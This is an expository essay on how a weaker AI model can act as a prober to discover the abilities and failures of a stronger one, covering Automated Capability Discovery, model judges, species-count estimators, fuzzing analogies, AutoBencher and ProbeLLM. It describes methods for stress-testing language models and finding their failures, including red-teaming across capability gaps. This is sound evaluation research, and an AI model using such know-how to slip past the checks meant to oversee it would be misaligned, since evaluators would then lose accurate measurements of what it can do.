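# Helping a weaker AI model discover what a stronger one can do: search, tools, composite tasks and mixed teams of probers

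## What limits a model that tests another model

People mostly find out what an AI language model can do by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A benchmark covers only what its makers thought to ask, and it stops being informative once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Researchers have therefore started using a second AI model to invent tests. This model can write thousands of tasks at a few cents each and adjust them to the model being tested.

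The testing model may never think of the task that would reveal an ability, or it may see the ability and mark it as an error. The risk is greatest when a new model is better than any model available to test it. Developers and outside evaluators try to compensate by giving the testing model a search procedure, documents and checking programs, tasks built from simpler ones, and help from human experts and other developers' models. To judge whether these additions uncover more abilities or only produce more tests, we first need to know how the method works without them and where it fails.

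### How Automated Capability Discovery works

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes the basic method in full. The *prober*, which the paper calls the scientist, is the model that invents the tests, and the *subject* is the model that takes them. A *judge*, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether each answer is right. The *answer key* is the reference answer or checking code that the judge scores against.

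Lu and colleagues seed the system's archive of tasks with trivial ones, such as repeating "Hello, world!" exactly. In each round, the prober gets the code of one archived task that the subject solved, summaries of others, and instructions to propose something different.

The prober proposes a task family, written as a short Python program. The program contains exactly two versions of the task, the instructions, and a scoring function that returns either 1 for success or 0 for failure. The prober also names the ability the family should measure and estimates its difficulty for a human on a scale from 1 to 5. It then has up to five rounds of revision. In each round, it sees how the subject did on the current draft, so it can fix broken code, close loopholes or make an easy task harder.

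The proposal then goes through a novelty filter. An embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, finds the five archived tasks most similar to the proposal. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, compares the proposal with those five and labels it either "interestingly new" or not. GPT-4o does this whichever model is the prober.

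The subject attempts each task five times, reasoning step by step before each answer, and passes if it succeeds at least 60% of the time. The prober's own code scores tasks that have a single right answer. For other tasks, the code calls a judge, again GPT-4o, which receives the instructions, the answer and any extra criteria from the prober, and returns yes or no. The answer key can be very basic. For a short-story task, it requires only that the story has at least 200 words, has a beginning, middle and end, and follows the prompt. The archive lists tasks that the subject consistently solves as discovered capabilities, and tasks that it consistently fails as failure modes.

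### GPT-4o as its own prober

In the main run, GPT-4o was the prober, subject and judge, so there was no gap in strength. Lu and colleagues counted every task family that passed the novelty filter, whether the subject succeeded or failed at it. Of 5,000 proposals, the filter kept 1,330, which a clustering program sorted into 25 groups, ranging from legal drafting and recipes to geometric patterns. The run cost $450, or about $0.10 for each task the prober created and $0.34 for each task the filter kept.

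GPT-4o passed about 89% of the kept tasks when each group's success rate is weighted by its size. It passed every task in the groups for legal text, dialogue, metaphor and cooking, but only 55% in advanced mathematics. The groups with perfect scores consist largely of open-ended writing, which code cannot easily score, so those results depend heavily on how strictly GPT-4o judged its own writing.

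To check the scoring, Lu and colleagues paid crowd workers with chatbot experience $0.25 per task to review the tasks and GPT-4o's answers, with a limit of two minutes per task. The raters found 92.2% of the tasks valid, meaning that the instructions made sense and fitted the ability being tested. Their verdicts on the answers matched the automatic scores with an F1 of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of automatic passes that the raters also passed) and recall (the share of the raters' passes that the automatic scoring also passed).

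An F1 of 0.86 is less impressive if most answers are good. If the humans passed four answers in five, for example, a judge that passed everything would score 0.89. Lu and colleagues describe their breakdown by difficulty as class-balanced, which should correct for this. The automatic judge was slightly too lenient, with more false passes than false fails.

The GPT-4o judge and the human raters agreed less on tasks that the raters called very difficult. As difficulty rose, the judge's pass rate stayed roughly level while the raters' pass rate dropped steeply. At least one of them is wrong about the hard tasks, and we cannot tell which from the survey. The judge may accept plausible but wrong answers, and a crowd worker with two minutes is poorly equipped to assess a task that needs specialist knowledge. In either case, the scores are least trustworthy on hard tasks, where an unexpected ability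 is most likely to appear.

About 20% of proposals still passed the novelty filter at the end of the run. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o had more abilities to discover, but one would also expect it when a fluent model writes variations and then approves them itself. Three shorter runs of 500 proposals, each with a different random start, produced tasks in much the same regions, which Lu and colleagues call a stable "capability signature" of the subject. Some of that signature probably comes from the prober. When GPT-4o tested Llama3-8B, a much weaker model from Meta, it produced 1,395 new tasks in broadly similar categories, whereas a different prober testing GPT-4o covered those regions and added others. The word *find* is best reserved for a distinct kind of ability or failure shown by the subject, not another test of a kind already seen. The figure of 1,330 is a count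 of tasks, and the number of finds among them is unknown.

Nobody found a good automatic way to pick out the surprising results either. The crowd workers called about 37% of tasks surprising, too many to be useful, and GPT-4o's own predictions of surprise included trivial successes and missed odd failures. Lu and colleagues chose the showcase examples by hand. One is a variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about five houses and their owners. They had not found this variant online, but the fifteen clues in the paper's appendix match those of the classic zebra puzzle, in circulation since the 1960s, so GPT-4o may have remembered the solution instead of working it out.

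### Four places where a weak prober falls short

A prober may fail to think of a task because it doesn't know the subject matter exists. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, so it cannot think to ask about a programming library or mathematical result from 2024, and would not know that anything was missing, although a newer model under test may know both well. Documents, human experts, and probers from other developers with different habits help with this. A search that uses past results to avoid areas already explored can also help, at least with ideas that the prober could have had but did not.

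A prober may build a task that has no solution. Lu and colleagues present one such task as a case of surprisingly good spatial reasoning. The subject must describe a solid from its projections. The front view shows a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, for a total height of 7, but the side view gives a total height of 5. No object fits both. GPT-4o described a pyramid that is 3 units from base to apex and also 5 units tall in total, and the answer counted as a success. The prober had up to five rounds to revise the task, and a few lines of arithmetic in code would have exposed the contradiction. Another remedy is to combine simpler tasks that the prober has already checked into a *composite task*, which requires the subject to do two or more of them together.

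A prober can write a sensible question that it cannot answer. In a run with a different prober, one task asked for a mathematical model of a cave ecosystem in which algae live on the light of glowing crystals, fish eat the algae, and predators eat the fish. GPT-4o gave the crystals the equation dx₁/dt = r₁x₁ − d₁x₁, where r₁ is the growth rate and d₁ is the loss rate. Unless those rates are equal, the crystals' only equilibrium is zero, and without their light the algae die out. The equilibrium GPT-4o listed with all species present therefore does not exist in general, but the task was recorded as a success. Because the subject chose its own equations, an answer key written in advance could not have contained the right equilibria. An *automatic checker*, a program that accepts or rejects an answer without relying on a model's judgment, could have solved the equations. Privileged information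 (documents, computed results or solutions that the subject does not see) serves the same purpose, and in a composite task the known answers to the parts can supply the answer to the whole.

A model that tests another model may fail to recognise a correct answer. Asked for the volume of a truncated cone of height 10 with radii 5 and 3, GPT-4o answered 490π/3, which is correct because the formula gives (10π/3)(25 + 15 + 9). The judge recorded a failure. It did the same with 1 and −2.5, the correct solutions of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0. Lu and colleagues suggest that brittle handling of the subject's output can cause such errors. The cone task, for example, asked for a detailed solution with all steps, but the scoring uses only the text after the word "Answer". Any reader can spot these mistakes because the problems come from school mathematics. If nobody on the testing side could have produced the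 correct answer, the same mistake would look like any other failure in the archive. Automatic checkers also address this limit, as do human experts and judges from other model families.

### Finding failures and finding abilities

Much of the work on automated testing counts failures. Finding abilities has different requirements from finding failures, so a prober that is good at one may not be good at the other.

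To establish a failure, the prober needs one case where it can be sure that the answer is wrong, and that case can be far below the subject's general level. One task in the GPT-4o run started with 5 and asked the subject to add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. GPT-4o answered 10, but the correct answer, which a line of code can compute, is 12. Another task asked it to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat". GPT-4o reversed and capitalised the words but did not change "dog". The prober in both cases was also GPT-4o, and it could have been a good deal weaker. The prober can find some failures without an answer key, because if it asks the same question twice in different words and gets two incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong. It mainly has to rule out that its own task was broken, and Lu and colleagues remind it of this possibility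 in its instructions.

A prober can discover an ability it lacks only by seeing the subject succeed. A *find beyond the prober* is a case where the subject reliably does tasks that the prober, without its additions, cannot solve. A single right answer is not enough, since it may be luck or memory. Even requiring at least three successes in five attempts is fairly loose, because a subject that gets a task right half the time, independently on each attempt, will meet that requirement exactly half the time. A judge must also accept each success.

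Lu and colleagues argue that this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one. This is clearly true for some tasks, such as checking a completed sudoku. Similarly, a model that could never find the prime factors of a large number can multiply two proposed factors and see whether the result matches. It is much less clear that a legal argument or a long proof in prose is easier to check than to write, and the results from studies of model judges are not encouraging.

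*Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that models assess other models' answers more accurately on questions they can answer correctly themselves. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measures the drop in an experiment where a large model compared pairs of answers from a smaller one, one written with a user's feedback and one without. The large model preferred the answer with feedback 87.7% of the time on queries where it could have improved the answer by itself, but 72.2% of the time on queries where it could not. Random choice would give 50%. The decline occurred even though the judge was the larger model.

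A model judge may not follow an answer key that contradicts what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that when the original key was replaced with one that contradicted the judges' knowledge, they tended to rule by that knowledge instead. When the replacement key agreed with their knowledge, their accuracy was almost the same as with the original key, which suggests that they understood the procedure. A weak prober could therefore miss a capability even with a correct key. If it has learned something false, it is inclined to mark the subject's correct answer as a failure.

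Adversarial testing also becomes much less effective once the subject is more capable than the model testing it, according to a study of more than 600 pairs of models by Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, offers a theory of why skill at one of the two jobs does not guarantee skill at the other. He describes an evaluator by how it divides its possible inputs into cells, with two inputs in the same cell when the evaluator cannot tell them apart. The evaluator must give all inputs in a cell the same verdict. If P(s) is what it perceives of an input s, and its verdict is g(P(s)), then P(s) = P(s′) implies the same verdict on s and s′. A judge that cannot distinguish a valid proof from one with a subtle gap must therefore pass both or fail both. Either way it is wrong about one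 of them, however many more attempts the subject makes.

If the subject draws every distinction the evaluator draws and some finer ones, it can still behave on any test the evaluator can grade as if it drew no finer ones, so the evaluator cannot tell whether it does. But if the evaluator separates two inputs that the subject does not, the subject has to give both the same reply, and an evaluator that tries both will notice. A pass therefore puts a lower bound on what the subject can distinguish, but never an upper bound. Mahran also points out that neither model's distinctions need to include all of the other's. An evaluator can be coarser than the subject almost everywhere and still separate one pair that the subject confuses, which is how a weak model catches a strong one in an error. For the same reason, a mixed group of evaluators can draw more distinctions than any one of its members.

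The theory simplifies real models by treating the subject's replies as a fixed function of the input. It also concerns only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for doing a task but not sufficient. For example, a program that copies its input back distinguishes every input without understanding any of them. The theory also does not indicate how many abilities a weaker prober would miss in practice.

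### Measurements with a weaker prober

Direct measurements of how well a weaker model can test a stronger one are hard to find, even in work from 2026, and some studies exclude the case by design. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a tool for comparing the safety of models on eight Norwegian scenarios. In their main experiments, they kept the prober and the judge at least as capable as the subject, because a weaker apparatus "cannot reliably probe or grade a stronger model". Their data on judges make this assumption reasonable. Using GPT-5's verdicts as the standard, they counted how often smaller judges rated a severe safety failure as minor or as a pass. A judge with 4 billion parameters did so in 44% of cases, and judges with 35 and 122 billion did so in about 10%, compared with 4% when GPT-5 was checked against itself. Stronger probers also lowered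 the subjects' safety scores. All these findings concern failures.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) comes nearest to testing recognition across a gap. It starts from a benchmark that the best existing models already solve, so scores no longer distinguish a new model from an old one. The researchers used the models available in one half-year as references and the releases of the next half-year as subjects. They kept only questions that the three strongest references had all answered correctly, and only correct solutions to them. A model judge compared the written solutions in pairs, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict how well each new model would do on harder questions. The mean squared error, on a statistical scale of ability, was 0.26, compared with 1.37 when assuming that every new model equals the average reference. The error did not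 grow as the new models moved further beyond the strongest reference, whereas it did for the three other methods in the study.

The one bad failure involved the first reasoning models in the sample, which appeared in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before they answer. Earlier judges underestimated all five of them in mathematics by 2 to 3 units on the ability scale. The error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for three conventional models from the same months, and it was still 3.37 with the reasoning text removed. A new way of working may therefore mislead an older judge more than greater ability does, although the two are hard to separate here because mathematical ability rose sharply at the same time.

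This is somewhat encouraging for discovery, because older judges can sometimes tell that a model is better than anything they have been calibrated on. But they were estimating one overall level for each subject area, from known-correct solutions to familiar questions. They did not have to invent a task or recognise an ability that was not already on the list.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a measurement that would come closer: run the same testing procedure, with the same budget, on larger and larger models and count the distinct failures it finds. He treats this as one of three ways to measure how the burden of correcting a model grows with its size, and he found no paper that measures that burden directly. Measuring abilities this way, rather than failures, would be harder because someone would need to know, independently of the prober, which abilities the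 larger models had and the prober lacked.

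## How to tell wider discovery from more tests

Suppose a developer gives a prober a search procedure or a set of documents, and the next run finds 30 abilities that earlier runs did not. The addition may be the reason, but the next run also included more tests, and some of those abilities would probably have appeared anyway. The developer can check this with a *volume control*, in which the unaided prober runs again with the same extra budget. Any new abilities found in that run are due to more testing alone.

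The budget has to include everything that takes time or money. An augmented prober that makes ten model calls for each test has an advantage over an unaided one that makes a single call, even if both produce 1,000 tests. Ideally, the two runs differ only in the addition being tested, because other conditions can also affect the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the results of red-teaming, in which evaluators search a system for weaknesses, can change significantly with the team's composition and instructions, the number of attack rounds and access to tools.

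### The measuring procedure

Before counting anything, the evaluators remove invalid tests, such as questions with contradictory conditions or wrong answer keys. They should apply the same checks to both runs, preferably without knowing which run a test came from. They also need to check the subject's apparent successes. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) does something similar for security failures. It counts only unique, validated vulnerabilities under a fixed query budget, measures how often each recurs in independent trials, and has an expert audit a sample for false positives.

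The evaluators then sort the remaining tests from both runs into finds, using a single grouping so that the same ability doesn't appear under two names and count as new. After the volume control, they list the finds that only the augmented prober made and compare their number with the number of new finds from the control. They should also compare the lists themselves, since two probers can each add 19 finds and have none in common.

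Finally, the unaided prober takes the augmented prober's tests itself, with the same number of attempts and the same pass mark as the subject. If it passes, the addition helped it think of a task it could already do. If it fails and the subject passes, the augmented prober has found an ability that the unaided prober lacks.

Even an unaided prober may make such a find. GPT-4o, for example, set a task about a cave ecosystem that it could not solve. In the paper on *AutoBencher*, a system that writes benchmarks automatically, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) argue that a prober's own capabilities limit how hard its questions can be. The example suggests this is too strong, but it is a reasonable assumption when the prober must also work out the correct answers alone.

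A find's absence from the control is weak evidence that the unaided prober could never make it. If each test has probability p of producing the find, n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A control of 1,000 tests therefore has a 37% chance of missing a find that turns up once in 1,000 tests on average. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests that turn up no failures. Bringing the chance of a miss below 5% takes 299 tests if the failure rate is 1%, and about 300,000 if it is one in 100,000. Kaur also points out that the failure rate depends on the testing procedure and the scoring rule as well as the model.

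### Estimating what a longer run would find

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes a well-known application of ecologists' methods to Shakespeare's vocabulary. Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted treated his known writings as the sample and each distinct word as a species. They concluded that their models were consistent with at least 35,000 words beyond those he used.

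Most of the information about unseen species comes from the rare ones. For example, a base run of n = 1,000 valid tests might produce S = 120 finds, with f₁ = 30 appearing in exactly one test and f₂ = 15 in exactly two. The *Good–Turing estimator* then gives a chance of f₁/n, or 3%, that the next test produces a new find. This is because a test picked at random from the 1,000, had it come last, would have added something new only if it produced a find that no other test produced, which is true of 30 tests in 1,000.

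The *Chao1 estimator* goes further and estimates the prober's *reach*, the set of finds it could make if it ran indefinitely. The formula is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂),

which here gives 120 + 30²/(2 × 15) = 150, because the factor (n − 1)/n is almost 1. The second term estimates the number of finds still missing. Suppose there are K rare finds, and each appears λ times on average in a run of this length. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, then predicts that Ke^−λ of them never appear, Kλe^−λ appear once and Kλ²e^−λ/2 appear twice. Squaring the number seen once and dividing by double the number seen twice leaves Ke^−λ, the number that never appeared. If some finds are rarer than others, the true number missing is larger, so 150 is best read as "at least 150".

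These methods also give a forecast for a longer run. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought them to software testing, including a formula for the new finds to expect from m further tests. With f₀ for the estimated number missing, it is

f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(nf₀ + f₁))^m].

With f₀ = 30 and m = 1,000, the result is about 19, so the unaided prober should have about 139 finds after 2,000 tests.

Now suppose the developer runs the second 1,000 tests with an augmented prober instead, and it makes 30 finds outside the original 120. The total is 150, which is 11 more than the forecast. If 6 of the 30 prove invalid, the excess drops to 5, so errors in a fifth of the new finds remove more than half of the apparent benefit.

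Even the excess of 11 could be due to chance. If f₁ and f₂ vary as Poisson counts do, the forecast of 19 has a standard error of about 5, and chance variation in the second run raises the total uncertainty to 6 or 7. An excess of 11 is therefore less than two standard errors, and an excess of 5 is less than one. Running the volume control several times would give a more reliable comparison than the formula. The formula is also reliable only for short extrapolations. Böhme cites advice from ecology to forecast no further than twice the original sample, which is exactly how far this example goes.

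The augmented prober's total of 150 also equals the estimated reach of the unaided one. We cannot rule out from the counts alone that the unaided prober would eventually have made all 30 finds, in which case the addition only made the prober faster. To find out, the evaluators have to look at what the 30 finds are and, if possible, run the control for much longer.

### Why the estimates stop at the prober's own reach

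Böhme limits his statistical claims to the inputs the testing program can generate from its starting files and its ways of changing them. The same limit applies to a prober. An ability the prober never tests for does not increase the number of finds seen once, so the Chao1 estimate is the same whether the subject has ten such abilities or ten thousand. A prober could make all 150 of its reachable finds and still miss most of what the subject can do.

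*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) proves a general version of this for systems that generate candidates, check them and learn from the ones they accept. If learning never gives a positive probability to a candidate that started with none, the system cannot discover anything outside its initial range. A language model can in principle produce almost any text, so for such models *NOVA* defines the range as the outputs that have a non-negligible probability within the available budget. Documents or a human expert might extend a prober's range in this sense, but Chao1 cannot predict by how much, because it uses only the unaided prober's results.

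The estimators also assume that the tests are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Lu and colleagues' prober violates this assumption by design, since earlier tasks shape its proposals. The formulas would give meaningless results on their archive because the novelty filter removes repeats. If each archived task counts as a find, every find appears exactly once, so Good–Turing would give a probability of 1 that the next test is new, and Chao1 would divide by zero. Using either estimator would require sampling many independent proposals from the prober and counting the repeats before any filter removes them.

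Avestimehr and colleagues show that when a prober keeps adapting, Good–Turing measures only the variety within the current batch, not how much remains undiscovered over the whole run. There is a correction for adaptive testing, but the evaluator must know how much more or less likely each test was than it would have been under the target distribution. A tester who chooses categories at random with known probabilities can calculate this. The calculation is much harder when a language model picks each question after reading a long archive.

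### Returns to volume in software testing

Software testers have far more data on the effects of running more tests. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds huge numbers of partly random inputs to another program to see whether it crashes. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL for a week on a library that reads image files, and the fuzzer found no crashes. He counted each distinct path through the library's code as a species to measure how much of the library's behaviour the fuzzer had explored.

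After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths. It had reached 447 of them exactly once and 70 exactly twice, which gave a Chao1 estimate of about 6,370 paths in total. Twelve hours later, AFL had found about 150 more, and the estimate had dropped to about 5,200. By the end of the week, it had found 5,392. The first estimate was too high, even though Chao1 is supposed to give a lower limit, and the second was too low. AFL reuses inputs that reach new code, so its samples are not independent. This can also make coverage jump suddenly. In the same experiment, the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the library's statements after ten minutes. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but actual coverage was 83.3%. Most of the other forecasts came within a percentage point.

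Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied the effect of adding machines, using more than four CPU years of data from nearly 300 open-source programs. They simulated the extra machines by dividing the recorded times. With 512 machines instead of one, the time to expose the same vulnerabilities fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. Finding new vulnerabilities was much harder, because each additional one required multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor. Extra machines helped even less on some programs, such as the network tool Wireshark, where 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

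The simulation assumes that machines share discoveries instantly and without overhead, which Böhme and Falk describe as optimistic. *UltraFuzz* (2020) disputes part of the law, with experiments in which the speedup from well-coordinated fuzzers exceeded the number of machines. Known vulnerabilities would then take less computing to find again, but this does not by itself show that new ones stop taking more and more computing to find. New ones still take many sessions to find. In *Raise or Check?* (2026), which simulates ways of allocating extra fuzzing, one simple strategy used 35,925 sessions to find 209 vulnerabilities, about 172 each.

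How quickly returns diminish depends on how much rarer each remaining find is than the last. If each is half as likely as the one before, each takes about twice as many tests as the one before, which is the kind of exponential growth that Böhme and Falk observed. Avestimehr and colleagues analyse a case in which the probabilities fall more slowly, with that of the j-th most common discovery proportional to j^−α, where α is greater than 1. The number of tests needed for D discoveries then grows as D^α, so if α is 2, twice as many finds take four times as many tests.

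This affects how long a comparison should run. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models a tester's speed separately from its ability to keep finding different kinds of vulnerability. In one set of scenarios, simple random fuzzers find nothing new after a few months, while more varied testers are still finding new vulnerabilities ten years later. An addition that only makes a prober faster could therefore look excellent in a short run, while one that widens its reach might show its value only after the unaided prober's finds have slowed. Plotting finds against budget for the aided and unaided probers is therefore better than comparing their totals.

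### Species estimates for language models

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied these estimators to language models to estimate how many mathematical theorems each one knows. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to name 20 theorems, checked the names against reference sites, merged different names for the same theorem and extrapolated the count to a hundred times as many answers. They used no separate prober, and they counted theorems a model could name, which requires much less than understanding or proving them.

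GPT-4o named fewer theorems than its predecessor GPT-3.5 (702 against 868) but had a higher estimated total (1,189 against 1,064). Li, Xin and colleagues consider the order of the estimates more plausible because GPT-4o had more training data. Other results are harder to believe. The estimate was 1,706 theorems for Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, and 1,331 for its 3-billion-parameter relative, but only 201 for Anthropic's much more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A low estimate may be misleading, because a model that keeps naming Pythagoras's theorem may know many others. The estimates also changed with the wording of the request and with the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The method therefore estimates how many theorems a model would name when asked in one particular way.

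The forecasts did well when the researchers held back part of their data and extrapolated by a factor of up to three, but that doesn't show how well they do at a factor of a hundred. When the researchers widened the definition to include lemmas, laws, formulas and similar items, the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 fell from 241 to 203. The true total cannot fall when more things count, so at least one of those estimates is wrong.

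*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next session with an AI system will show a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. A developer who recalculates the Good–Turing estimate of this probability after every session and stops as soon as it looks low will tend to stop when the estimate happens to be too low. The paper's bound holds at all times simultaneously, with a chosen probability such as 95%, so the developer can check it as often as they like.

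They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. To certify that the chance of a new category was below 10%, the method needed an average of 3,045 correctly labelled sessions. With a cheap, imperfect judge and a correction for its errors, it needed only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions. The bound applies to the failures that users would encounter, and a rare ability could easily remain in the 10% that the developer accepts.

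### AutoBencher's novelty formula

Instead of counting finds, one can ask whether a new test changes what we believe about several models. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues do this in AutoBencher, where the prober can consult documents and tools and uses earlier results to choose topics. They take a set of models with known scores on old tests and fit a regression that predicts each model's score on the new test from its old scores. They then define

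novelty = 1 − rank correlation between the actual and predicted scores.

If the models finish in the predicted order, the correlation is 1 and the novelty is 0. If the model predicted to come first out of five comes last and the others keep their order, Spearman's rank correlation, a common choice, is 0 and the novelty is 1. If the order is completely reversed, the correlation is −1 and the novelty is 2.

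The formula is good at detecting unexpected weaknesses or strengths that change how models rank. With GPT-4 as the prober, AutoBencher found that Google's Gemini Pro, one of the best models on existing history tests, did worse than some far smaller models, such as Mistral-7B, on questions about the Permian extinction and Fordism. By contrast, MMLU, a popular benchmark of academic subjects, ranks models almost exactly as earlier benchmarks do, with a correlation of 94%. A test can therefore be difficult but reveal little about how models differ.

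The formula may miss an ability that only the strongest model has, which is the case that matters most for finding abilities beyond the prober. If that model passes a new kind of task and all the others do poorly in the expected order, the ranking is exactly as predicted and the novelty is 0. The formula also needs several models, so it cannot be used to tell whether a test reveals anything new about one subject alone. If the regression has at least as many adjustable weights as there are models, it can usually fit any set of scores perfectly, and then nothing looks novel.

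Noise can also produce a high novelty score without any discovery. If the answer key is random, the models finish in a random order, and the expected correlation with the prediction is about 0. The broken test therefore has an expected novelty of about 1, the same as the test in which the best of five models comes last. AutoBencher's overall objective adds difficulty and the spread of scores to novelty, but neither would reliably remove such a test.

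### Measures that reward the wrong thing

Error rates have a similar problem. AutoBencher defines a test's difficulty as the error rate of the best model, so a question with a wrong answer key that no model matches counts as maximally difficult. Suppose a model answers 90% of sound questions correctly. If a fifth of the questions have wrong keys and the model never happens to match them, its accuracy falls to 72% and its error rate nearly triples, from 10% to 28%. A search that favours difficult questions will tend to collect defective ones, unless something outside the prober checks the answers.

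Defective tests also do more damage as a run goes on, because genuine discoveries become rarer while false ones keep arriving at the same rate. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. In the worked example, the chance that a test finds something new falls from 3% to about 1.1% over the second 1,000 tests. If another 1% of tests are defective but pass the validity check and look new, they make up a quarter of the apparent finds at the start and almost half at the end.

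Many studies measure how varied a prober's tests are by the distance between their embeddings. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports failure rates two to five times higher than those of other language-model methods, with greater variety in meaning. Such variety is useful to a developer who wants many different failing inputs, but two tests of the same ability can have very different embeddings. A test might ask for 17 plus 25 as a bare sum or within a story about a lighthouse keeper, and the wording would differ greatly. Tests can also look very similar when a model may be able to pass only one of them, as with multiplying two-digit numbers and multiplying twenty-digit numbers. A prober that gets credit for distance can easily earn it with odd settings and phrasing.

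Different measures of variety can give opposite results. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares 38 models by how well a compression program can exploit similarities in their answers, and tests whether the result predicts which models fail on the same questions. The relationship reversed after a correction for the mix of characters in the answers. Similarity in meaning also did not establish whether two models would fail together.

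Grouping tests into clusters gives a number that looks more like a count of finds, but it depends on the settings. Lu and colleagues' 1,330 tasks formed 25 groups, and a finer setting could have produced hundreds. The species estimators are especially sensitive to this because they depend on finds that appear only once or twice. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) explains that grouping by wording counts paraphrases as separate items, which inflates the number of items seen once and so the Good–Turing estimate. If 10 of the 30 finds seen once in the worked example were rewordings of common ones, the base run would have 110 finds instead of 120, its estimated reach would fall from 150 to 123, and the forecast for another 1,000 tests would fall from 19 new finds to 10. The same problem arises with fuzzers. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information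 Systems* (2023) rejects species statistics for them, partly because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause.

The evaluators cannot avoid these choices, but they can make them before seeing the results and repeat the count with coarser and finer groups. An excess that appears at only one setting is weak evidence of wider discovery. The evaluators can also ask people to judge whether pairs of tests that the program separated really require different abilities.

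The prober should not decide whether its own tests cover new subjects, because changing the prober would then also change the standard. A prober with access to documents may count each library it reads about as a new subject, even if all the tasks require the same simple lookup. Using one fixed judge for both runs keeps the standard the same, although the judge can still be wrong about both.

Li, Hays and colleagues also require that adding old cases to the record never makes a familiar failure count as new. Lu and colleagues' filter does not guarantee this, because it considers only the five nearest archived tasks. As the archive grows, closer tasks may displace the one that GPT-4o would have recognised as a match, so GPT-4o may accept a task it would have rejected earlier in the run.

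## Directing the search with past results

A prober that ignores its earlier results keeps returning to the topics that come to it most easily. While building AutoBencher, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to propose well-known topics, which were too easy for the models under test. In a directed search, the prober or a program around it records how the tested model did and uses those results to choose the next test. This may uncover abilities or failures that the prober would rarely have tested for, but it may also produce hundreds of variants of the first failure found.

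### AutoBencher's running list

AutoBencher keeps a list of topics, each with the subject's accuracy. In history, the list might begin with important events of the Second World War at 90%, key figures of the industrial revolution at 93% and the history of science at 70%. GPT-4 uses the list to propose five new topics on which it predicts low accuracy. The program discards obscure ones, using Wikipedia page views as a guide. GPT-4 then writes 50 questions on each remaining topic using the relevant articles, and the subject answers without them. The program adds the new topics and accuracies to the list. After eight rounds, it ranks every topic by novelty, difficulty and the spread of scores across many models, and keeps the best one. A run costs about $15, and proposing topics uses 6% of the tokens.

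To measure what the list contributes, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues removed it and asked GPT-4 for important, difficult and varied topics instead. The prober still had its documents, and the program still did the final ranking. In history, including the list raised novelty from 0.24 to 0.39 and difficulty from 0.257 to 0.440, meaning the best model's accuracy fell from about 74% to 56%. Difficulty also rose in economics (from 0.206 to 0.321) and science (from 0.144 to 0.475). Novelty rose less in those subjects, and the change in science, from 0.35 to 0.39, was well within the margin of error.

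These results make sense because the list holds one subject's accuracy on each topic. This can help GPT-4 find difficult topics, but it doesn't directly help it find ones that change how models rank. The list is also only a rough guide to difficulty, because a subject whose true accuracy on a topic is 70% can easily score anywhere from 57% to 83% on 50 questions.

GPT-4 was at least as strong as most of the models it tested, and the experiment compared one winning topic per run. The experiment therefore shows that search reaches harder topics, but not whether search makes more discoveries. The winning topics included the Permian extinction and Fordism, which GPT-4 could have named without any search, but the list probably made it more likely to name them.

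### ProbeLLM's two trees

AutoBencher lets GPT-4 decide whether to stay with a topic where the subject is weak or look elsewhere. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula to decide. It first asks the subject questions from an existing benchmark until it has a set number of failures. Each failure becomes a starting point in two search trees, in which every new test branches off from an earlier one.

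The first tree, Macro, is for broad exploration. The program periodically groups the tests so far by their embeddings, shows the prober the most central test from each group, and asks for a question on a topic different from all of them. The second tree, Micro, is for local variation. The prober changes details of a single test, such as a name or an attribute, and stays on the same topic.

In each round, the program chooses one of the trees and then moves down it, branch by branch, until it reaches a test that has room for another offshoot. At each step it takes the branch with the highest value of

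E/N + β√(ln M / N),

where N is the number of tests generated from that branch so far, E is the number of failures among them, and M is the number of tests generated from the parent. The first term is the observed failure rate, and the second is a bonus for branches that the program has seldom tried. The constant β sets the size of the bonus.

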